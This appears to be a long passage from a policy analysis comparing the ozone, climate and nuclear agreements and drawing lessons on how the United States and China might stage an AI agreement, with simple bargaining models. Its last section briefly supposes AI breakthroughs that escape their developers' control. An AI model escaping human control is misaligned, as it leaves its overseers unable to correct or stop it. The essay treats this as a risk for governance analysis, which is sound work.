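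Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries that used little could delay these limits by ten years. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996. They have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol covers.

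The Vienna Convention gave diplomats a schedule and scientists a shared body of data, but the chemical companies probably mattered more to what followed. American producers expected regulation at home whatever happened abroad, so they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, thought in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after scientists tied the ozone losses to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals.

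As substitutes became available, the members could tighten the limits quickly because the protocol let them do so without a new treaty. They can change the cuts for a listed chemical by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member six months after formal notice. Only adding a new chemical requires ratification. In practice the members have decided by consensus, but a lone objector had little hope of blocking a change permanently.

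Trade limits and money brought in the countries with the least reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and stopped buying their refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. South Korea, a large exporter of such products, joined in 1992, partly because of these limits. China and India wanted help with the costs. The London meeting created a fund of $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

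Let *k* be what it costs a country to give up CFCs, *b* the benefit it gets from its own cuts, *t* the trade it would lose by staying out, and *f* what the fund would pay it. It should join when

*b* + *t* + *f* > *k*.

With *k* at 50 and *b* at 5, a country stays out if there are no trade limits and no fund. If staying out would lose it 25 in trade and joining would bring it 25 from the fund, it joins. If substitutes then halve the cost, the trade limits are enough without the fund. The substitutes therefore probably did the most, since they made every other rule easier to accept. The fund and the trade limits spread the cuts to countries that would otherwise have kept increasing their use, and the adjustment rule saved years of ratification.

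### Climate talks from Rio to Antalya

The 1992 UN climate convention also started without binding limits. Rich countries accepted only a goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

The next round of talks faced two incompatible conditions. In Berlin in 1995, developing countries secured a promise that the talks would create no new duties for them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a protocol binding rich countries unless developing countries accepted scheduled commitments in the same period. Governments kept the Berlin promise when they adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required only rich countries to cut their emissions, to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.

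President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. China, which had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006. The Senate's condition kept the United States out of a treaty senators disliked, but it did not get China to accept a target.

At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, negotiators traded concessions instead. China had resisted outside scrutiny of its emission cuts. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but only if all major economies agreed to transparency. The resulting accord included the money, along with regular reports and "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. A handful of countries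 objected, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. Rich countries reached $100 billion two years late. Still, the large developing countries had accepted international review of their own climate measures for the first time.

For the Paris conference of 2015, negotiators reversed the usual order by collecting national pledges before settling the agreement. More than 180 countries submitted pledges before or during the conference, after the United States and China had announced theirs together in November 2014, so diplomats in Paris did not have to bargain over each country's number. They agreed on a long-term goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. The agreement requires countries to submit a stronger pledge every five years but does not oblige them to achieve what they pledge. Governments settled most of the reporting rules in 2018 and the main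 rules for carbon markets in 2021.

Ten years later, the pledges are far too small for the goal. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated in October 2026 that emissions need to fall 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent, even if every country kept them. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's summary, which puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion for a path that only stays below 2°C. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

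The five-yearly pledges have not closed the gap. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said in 2025 that governments had made three attempts and "each time they have landed off target," the Mail & Guardian reports. A year later, ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported that warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments fully delivered their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. The 2.6°C figure was slightly worse than the year before, partly because the United States had left. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, also found that the latest round of targets had not meaningfully improved the outlook.

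The Paris Agreement may still have slowed the growth of emissions. Carbon Brief reports that emissions rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent since 2016. UNEP has credited the agreement with lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025)). But solar and wind power grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and it is hard to tell how much of that growth the agreement caused.

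The members also find it hard to change the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that at the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, they agreed on 36 agenda items but not on the main political text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They wrote for the Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries, and European delegates would presumably blame the countries that rejected that wording. The members also failed to agree on what future national pledges should contain, so they left that question to the next conference. Unlike the ozone treaty's members, they have never adopted a rule for deciding such matters by vote.

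The United States left the Paris Agreement on January 27, 2026, and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It had previously left the agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Developing countries had by then made their own pledges, much as the Senate had demanded in 1997. But both their pledges and the American ones were voluntary, so President Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote and President Trump could leave without one.

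### Deep limits or many members

Some scholars think that weak treaties become effective because members learn how to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading figures in what critics call the managerial school, observed that states usually keep their agreements with little threat of punishment. When states fail to comply, the usual causes are unclear rules, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes they cannot control. The school's remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. On this view, a broad, undemanding treaty is a good start because it gives many governments experience and makes the required behavior normal.

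In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states keep these treaties because they choose easy ones. They compare the evidence to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. They judge a treaty by its depth, which they define as how far states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet arms treaty, let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had already planned.

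In their model, deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by the same amount. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a while. Threatening to do this for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even a threat never to cooperate again sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is general, so a country that has kept a small promise under a mild threat may still break a large one.

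Some of their evidence fits the model well. When world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, members also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. A pollution plan for the Mediterranean won consensus by leaving out meaningful limits, and pollution increased. From 1954 to 1978, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to more than thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports turn away or detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

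The Montreal Protocol is a harder case for Downs and colleagues. They call it shallow, citing studies which found that companies made most of the early cuts before the protocol was ratified and were willing to make them anyway. They are probably right about the 1987 cuts. But they wrote in 1996, three years before developing countries had to freeze their CFC use, so they could not have assessed the cuts in China and India. Their theory explains the later phase-out reasonably well, since the trade limits were a form of enforcement, but the fund is the kind of help the managerial school recommends.

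Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. CFC substitutes had this effect on cooperation over ozone, and cheap solar panels are having it on cooperation over climate. But Downs and colleagues object that policymakers know much less about how to produce such changes than about how to punish cheats.

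If deep limits need committed members, it may be better to start with a few. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper. Suppose eleven countries are ranked by how much pollution they want to allow, from least to most. If all eleven vote on one common limit, they will settle on what the sixth country wants. If only the first five join, they will settle on what the third wants, which is stricter. The five can admit the others later, as those countries come to accept tighter limits.

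Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the result depends on giving every member the same limit. Under the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, permitted levels differed from country to country. In Gilligan's numerical example, four countries would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each, lowers the total to about 2.2. A treaty that excludes the fifth lowers the total only to about 3.5, because the fifth country still emits 2 and the others cut less when it makes no cuts in return.

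The excluded country is better off outside, since it benefits from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan avoids the problem by assuming that no treaty takes effect unless every invited country accepts, and admits that real treaties rarely work like that. His result is useful for deciding whom to invite and what limits to offer, but it does not explain how to make a reluctant country accept.

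### Preconditions at the end of the process

Many treaties contain a version of Gilligan's rule in their conditions for entry into force. Like a precondition for talks, such a condition lets a government insist that its rivals be bound too, but talks can start before the condition is met. A country that ratifies early also runs less risk of restraining itself alone.

| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | How long it took |
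|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 members with two thirds of world use of the listed chemicals | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 members, including rich countries with 55 percent of the rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 members with 55 percent of world emissions | 11 months |
| Complete nuclear test ban, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

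The Montreal Protocol needed few ratifications to take effect, but its members had to account for enough of the problem. When it took effect, Gilligan notes, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption. No single country could have stopped it, except perhaps the United States.

Under Kyoto, countries with more than 45 percent of the relevant emissions could together block the treaty. The United States had about 36 percent and could not block it alone, but once it refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia used this position to win extra credit for its forests in 2001. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified Kyoto that November. The Paris Agreement used the same percentages but applied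 them to global emissions, and its pledges were easy to accept. China and the United States, with about 38 percent between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and enough other countries followed within weeks for the agreement to take effect.

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final talks. Russia, Britain and China wanted to be sure that the treaty would also bind India, Pakistan and Israel. India opposed the treaty, objected to being listed and refused to sign, but its place on the list gave it a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. By the end of 2023, after Russia had withdrawn its ratification, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, and each of the nine states could cite the others as a reason not to ratify.

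The test ban has had some value. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device, even though the treaty binds nobody. This is fair evidence for the managerial school's view that a treaty can shape behavior without enforcement. But the established nuclear powers had already tested as much as they needed to, so by the standard of Downs and colleagues they gave up little.

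### Who should start an AI agreement

The ozone case suggests that the signatories' share of the problem matters more than their number. For limits on the most advanced models, the United States and China account for most of the problem, so an agreement between just those two would cover most of it. A group of like-minded democracies could probably agree on stricter rules, but China would then be Gilligan's fifth country, free to continue while the others slowed down. American companies would cite that in opposing any limit that cost them much.

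An agreement among all states would be slow and probably shallow if it required consensus. It is better suited to helping countries that lack their own testers and incident teams, where the managerial school's remedies make sense. The UN framework and the Paris Call could provide that help while the United States and China negotiate limits separately.

Gilligan's result also matters for whether all members should have the same limit. A shared ceiling gives members a reason to raise it for each reluctant newcomer, while separate limits let newcomers join without weakening anyone else's. But Japan came to resent the unequal limits in the naval treaties, and a model that counts only emissions doesn't account for national pride.

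Two of the ozone treaty's tools would transfer fairly well to AI. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out, as the MIRI draft proposes, and offer computing power for medicine or science to those that joined, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerator factories. Both tools would work on smaller countries that depend on imported chips, but they would be weaker against China, which makes its own chips and would have to join at the start anyway. As in the tanker case, rules about equipment, such as sensors on data centers, may be easier to enforce than rules about conduct, provided a site without the equipment can lose something valuable, such as its supply of new chips.

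A condition for entry into force would protect both countries, but one weighted by computing power could let the treaty take effect without China. If the United States had seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, as Rhodium Group estimates under looser export controls, China would have only 12.5 percent of the two countries' total. The United States alone could then meet a 55 percent threshold, and only a threshold above 87.5 percent would require both countries. Naming the two countries and letting others join later would be simpler. A longer list of required states would give each of them the veto India had in 1996.

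### Tightening a limit on a fast technology

Ozone diplomacy was fast for a treaty process, but countries took 33 months after signing the Montreal Protocol to first agree on tighter cuts. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about nine times in 33 months and more than sixteen times in the five years between rounds of Paris pledges. They would triple even in the six months before an ozone adjustment takes effect.

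The ozone negotiations also got easier each year, because better substitutes made deeper cuts cheaper. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models, and cheating gets easier as training methods improve. An AI limit that starts weak would therefore become harder to tighten each year, unless accidents frightened both governments or researchers found ways to make powerful models reliably safe.

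Delay in setting adequate limits could do more permanent harm with AI than it did with the ozone layer. The 1987 cuts were too small, but CFCs break down over decades and the layer is recovering. Delay on climate change carries more risk of permanent harm, since UNEP warns that each extra year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets and coral. If a dangerous AI model spread, its copies would not break down as CFCs do, and no later limit would remove them.

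A weak start is still defensible for hotlines, shared tests and work on verification, where the first step does not prevent a stronger one. For a limit on training, the first agreement would have to provide for later tightening. Majority voting would not ensure this, because a two-thirds vote in a treaty with two members requires both. The two governments could agree that the limit tightens on fixed dates unless both vote to keep it unchanged. A government that wanted to delay would then need its rival's consent, whereas under the climate rules any objector can prevent a change. Such a clause would make the first agreement more demanding and therefore harder to sign, and neither country has shown any interest in one.

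### What would settle the dispute

The ozone and climate agreements differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Researchers could list every treaty since 1945 that began without binding limits on a harmful activity, then record whether binding limits followed within ten years. They would also note whether a cheap substitute for the activity, trade limits, a fund or a voting rule was in place before the tightening began. If weak treaties often tightened without a cheap substitute, the case for starting with a weak AI agreement would be much stronger. If they almost never did, governments should not expect a US-China dialogue to lead to a cap on its own.

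The dialogue itself could also provide direct evidence. Before the two governments sign their first agreement on AI, independent forecasters could publish how many large training runs and model releases they would expect in each country over the next year without the dialogue. Outsiders would learn little from full compliance with an agreement that left those numbers unchanged. But if a second agreement, within a year of the first, led a company to cancel or postpone an expected run, supporters of a weak start would have their best evidence yet. Companies might exaggerate their plans to make later restraint look larger, so the forecasters should rely on chip orders and construction already under way.

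## Which order of steps makes an agreement last?

An agreement lasts only as long as each government expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. The order of steps matters because it determines how much each side has handed over, and how much it still stands to gain, whenever one considers quitting.

### What a cheat gains and loses

Suppose two countries have agreed to restrain themselves and decide again in each round whether to comply. A country gets *R* in each round when both comply, *T* in a round when it cheats while the other complies, and *P* in each round after the agreement collapses. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. If the other country answers cheating by never cooperating again, complying is worth *R* / (1 − *w*) in total. Cheating is worth *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*), which is one very good round followed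 by many poor ones. Complying is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* at 5, *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, the weight on future payoffs must be at least 0.5. If smaller steps cut *T*, the payoff from cheating, to 3.5, a weight of 0.2 is enough, so even a fairly impatient government would comply.

Dividing an agreement into steps lowers the required weight only if the steps reduce what a cheat can take by a larger proportion than they reduce the benefits of complying. If they halve both, so that *T* is 3 and *R* is 2, the required weight is still 0.5. Quick detection helps because it leaves a cheat less time. After the last step, a country that has received its final reward has nothing more to lose, so some rewards need to continue for as long as the limits do.

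The weight also depends on how likely the agreement is to last until the next round. Suppose a government values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, but sees only an even chance that its partner's next leader will keep the deal. Its weight is then about 0.48, so it would cheat on the first version of the agreement but keep the one with smaller steps.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to settle

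When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must choose terms before they can enforce them. If they expect a deal to last for decades, slightly better terms will benefit them for decades, so each side has more reason to hold out.

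In his model, two states prefer different versions of a deal, and each waits for the other to give in. Let *s* be the difference between the better and the worse version for each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each loses per year without a deal, and *r* the rate at which both discount the future. If they do not settle immediately, the average wait is

*s* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*)].

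With *s* at 1, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within one year is about 63 percent. If the states cared more about the future and discounted it by only 5 percent, the average wait would be two years, and the chance of agreement within one year would fall to 39 percent.

The model allows only two deals. States that can compromise between them may settle sooner, though Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer. He also finds that states agree faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. That favors a three-month joint halt in AI training over a permanent cap as the first limit, because neither government would have much reason to spend a year arguing over three months. But a short halt gives each side less reason to comply, unless both expect a longer agreement to follow.

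When states doubt that any deal could be enforced, Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign a vague agreement, or not bargain at all. The US-China dialogue on AI, which has produced a forum and an undefined incident channel, fits this prediction well.

### North Korea's three attempts

In the early 1990s North Korea had a reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium for bombs, and would not let the IAEA find out how much plutonium it had already made. On October 21, 1994, the negotiators Robert Gallucci and Kang Sok Ju signed the *Agreed Framework*. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and related plants within a month, under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange two reactors less suited to making bomb material, along with fuel oil until the first was ready. A consortium formed to carry out the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North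 Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

The hardest steps came last. North Korea had to accept full inspection only when a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, but before it received the key nuclear parts. It would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that this schedule postponed dismantlement and the inspection of suspected waste sites for at least five years. Meanwhile, North Korea kept its plants and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and the United States kept the reactor parts.

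The freeze held for eight years, but the rewards came late. Clinton (1994) had promised in *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances* to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors. Less than three weeks later, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal. The target date for the reactors was 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

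That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and extracted plutonium from the stored rods.

President George W. Bush distrusted the deal, but North Korea appears to have begun the enrichment work before he took office, so he did not cause the cheating. His administration's response probably made the outcome worse, because ending the oil deliveries also ended the freeze on the plutonium program, which was more advanced. The order of steps had also contributed to the problem, since inspectors were watching the frozen sites but had no right to search widely for others until construction of the reactors was well under way.

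In September 2005, six governments including North Korea and the United States adopted a different formula, "commitment for commitment, action for action." They began to apply it after a delay over frozen bank accounts and North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 and started disabling its plants in exchange for more oil. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration of its plutonium work and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

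The parties had not agreed how to check North Korea's declaration. American negotiators wanted inspectors to take samples, which could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had made. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice acknowledged that Washington was bringing verification forward from a later phase. North Korea stopped disabling its plants in August and resumed after the United States took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in October. In December it refused to make a written commitment to allow sampling, and the talks collapsed.

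This deal broke down while Bush was still president, so a change of American government was not the cause. The negotiators had matched actions with rewards but had not settled when inspections would happen or what they would include. Other events may have hardened North Korea's position, including Kim Jong Il's apparent stroke that August and a tougher new government in South Korea.

At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions. President Trump wanted him to give up other sites as well, and left without an agreement. Kim's offer would have required Trump to give up most of his leverage while North Korea kept its warheads and hidden plants, and the American demand would have required Kim to disarm before he had secured much in return. They could have traded part of Yongbyon for a limited and reversible sanctions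 waiver, but did not agree on one. The less formal restraint that had begun before the summit continued after it, and North Korea did not test another long-range missile until 2022.

### Libya disarmed first

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced after secret talks with Britain and the United States that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment in January 2004, and a ship took most of the rest in March. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions over the following months and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya got some rewards while it was disarming, but most came after its nuclear program was gone.

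The agreement lasted by ordinary standards. Libya did not restart its nuclear program, and the United States delivered the main rewards. But in March 2011, the United States, Britain and France began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to weaken the country before an attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Libya's surrender of its equipment with Iran's refusal. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials reacted angrily.

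Their conclusion goes further than the case supports. Libya was years from having a bomb, with much of its equipment still in boxes, and the intervention was a response to a revolt that nobody had foreseen in 2003. Gaddafi might have fallen even if he had kept the program. But other rulers noticed that he had given up something he could not quickly rebuild in exchange for relations that a later government could end.

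### Iran after 2015

The nuclear deal that Iran and six powers reached in July 2015 also put disarmament steps first, but those steps were easier to reverse. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and stored the rest under IAEA monitoring. It sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. On January 16, 2016, the IAEA confirmed these steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day.

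This first exchange worked well. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Barack Obama's administration had negotiated the deal but had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave on his own authority.

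A change of US president broke the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The order of steps made it look easy for Washington to leave, because Iran had already removed centrifuges and Washington could restore sanctions with a signature. Iran waited a year after the US withdrawal, then exceeded the deal's limits in stages, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. When Biden tried to revive the deal, the two sides argued over who should move first. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give.

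In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites two days before a planned round of US-Iran talks, and the United States joined the bombing. That August, Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal that let any member restore UN sanctions without facing a Security Council veto, and the sanctions returned in September. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that new American and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026 killed Khamenei.

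Trump signed another agreement on June 17, 2026, this time giving Iran large rewards at the start. It called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium but let it sell oil freely at once, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Five days earlier, ABC News' *What the US says is in the potential Iran war agreement* (2026) had quoted an official as saying the economic rewards would depend on Iran meeting its obligations.

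*Iran says draft US deal includes oil sanctions waiver, nuclear limits* (Reuters, 2026) reports an Iranian official's account of the final draft of a US-Iran deal, under which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz while the United States lifted its naval blockade. The two countries would then discuss a final deal over 60 days. Analysts quoted in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) saw the familiar trade of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance said on June 22 that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return.

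The agreement was failing by early July. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and accused Iranian officials of not honoring what they had negotiated, while Iran accused Washington of constant violations. Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) reports that analysts considered the text vague on key points and that the memorandum left the fate of the nuclear program to the second phase. China Daily's *US-Iran pact expires with no breakthrough* (2026) reports that the 60 days ran out in mid-August.

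Both governments that made the June deal were still in power when it failed. Putting the nuclear issue second may have made the deal possible to sign, but the two sides fell out over the strait and other matters before settling it. The delay also left inspectors without access. In November, AP reported that Iran still had not let the IAEA verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. The only site inspectors had visited since the June 2025 war was the Bushehr power plant.

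By late 2026 the order of steps was in dispute. Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments replied that inspectors were ready and no technical obstacle remained. Iran's foreign ministry also wanted the American blockade to end before a final accord or the reopening of the strait, according to *Reuters Reports U.S.-Iran Deal Draft Circulating as Iran Sets Strait Terms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

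Reuters' *Iranians have left Doha talks, draft proposal for US deal being circulated* (2026) reports that a draft deal between Iran and the US was circulating in early November. On November 29, Iran's foreign minister promoted a two-day plan for reopening the strait, but the two countries were not yet carrying it out, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran, US yet to reach point of implementing two-day plan* (2026). The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the return of its inspectors. That may be the most practical idea, since a visit to one bombed site would commit neither side to much.

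### One possible sequence for AI

The table gives an illustration of how the United States and China could stage an agreement on AI. Neither government has proposed it.

| Stage | What each side gives | What it keeps if the other quits | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident alerts, from the start | Prompt notice of serious failures at its laboratories | All its chips, models and training runs | The rival's knowledge of those failures |
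| 2. Declarations, by month 3 | A list of its large data centers and their chips | Everything above, plus the rival's list | The rival's knowledge of its sites and computing power |
| 3. Trial inspections, months 3 to 9 | Access to a few commercial data centers | Everything above, plus the test results | Whatever the inspectors learned |
| 4. Joint halt, months 9 to 12 | No large training runs | Its chips, staff and existing models, and the right to resume at once | Up to three months of lost training |
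| 5. Caps, from month 12 | A lasting limit on training, with monitoring | Its chips and the ability to resume training | Training it gave up while the rival may have cheated |

Until the fourth stage, the countries exchange only information and access. These are hard to take back, so each list should contain no more than the next stage needs. If China quit during the halt, American companies could resume the next day, having lost at most three months of their lead. No stage would require the two countries to delete models or destroy chips. If they later wanted to, they should do it in matched batches, so that neither ended up in Libya's position.

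North Korea's experience in 2008 is a reason to settle the inspection rules early. The text that opens the first stage should specify what inspectors may examine in the third and fifth stages, including which computer records they can sample. The governments could still revise the technical details after the trials, but neither could honestly claim it had never agreed to sampling.

China would probably want access to computing power in return. This could be a quota of rented computing power that grew at each stage and continued under the cap. China could still lose that access, unlike chips already delivered. American officials would have to watch what Chinese companies trained on the rented chips, and Beijing might dislike depending on rented computing power.

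If the sequence began in early 2027, the caps would be about a year old when a new president takes office in January 2029. A law fixing the rental terms would be harder to abandon than a president's promise, though a later Congress could repeal it. Requiring six months' notice before leaving would also give the other side time to prepare, if both sides kept to the limits during that time.

On METR's trend, AI time horizons would grow nearly sixfold during the nine months of small steps before the halt. The governments could run the first three stages together and start the halt after four months, when time horizons would have roughly doubled. But they would have fewer test results when training stopped, so cheating might go unnoticed for longer. This trade is probably reasonable for a three-month halt but would be much riskier for a lasting cap.

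### When one breakthrough could decide everything

Repeated steps discourage cheating only if the victim can punish it afterward. That may not be possible with AI. If a system trained in secret gave one country lasting military or economic dominance, that country would have little to fear from the agreement's collapse.

The repeated game shows where the limit lies. Keep *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, and suppose that cheating for one round brings a decisive breakthrough with probability *q*, after which the cheat gets 10 in every later round. If there is no breakthrough, the agreement collapses as before. Complying is at least as good when

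3 ≥ (1 − *w*) × *T* + *w* × (1 + 9*q*).

With *T* at 5 and no chance of a breakthrough, the required weight on the future is 0.5. With a 10 percent chance it is about 0.65, and with a 20 percent chance about 0.91. Above roughly 22 percent, even a government that valued the future as much as the present would cheat. Cutting *T* to 3.5 does not move the 22 percent limit, because smaller steps reduce what a cheater gains in the first round but do not affect the rounds that follow a breakthrough.

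Governments that have not cheated face this danger too. The political scientist Tingley notes that a side expecting to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. A rival that cares a lot about the future then has more reason to fight early, so patience can make conflict more likely. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars and in disputes over things that change future power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. A country that expected its rival's next model to be decisive might prefer sabotage to another round of trial inspections.

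Negotiators can still lower *q* by setting the cap well below the level at which they expect a breakthrough and by using sensors that flag a forbidden run before it finishes. Neither measure would be enough if a breakthrough needed little computing power, or if existing models could achieve it through research that inspectors could not see.

Honest incident alerts could also change what each government expects to gain from a breakthrough. If half of all breakthroughs escaped control and left the cheat with nothing, the average payoff afterward would fall from 10 to 5, and the limit on *q* would rise from about 22 percent to 50 percent. The alerts could therefore help more than their place at the start of the sequence suggests. A government that saw its rival repeatedly lose control of its models might become less willing to gamble on a secret model, unless it believed its engineers would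 do better.
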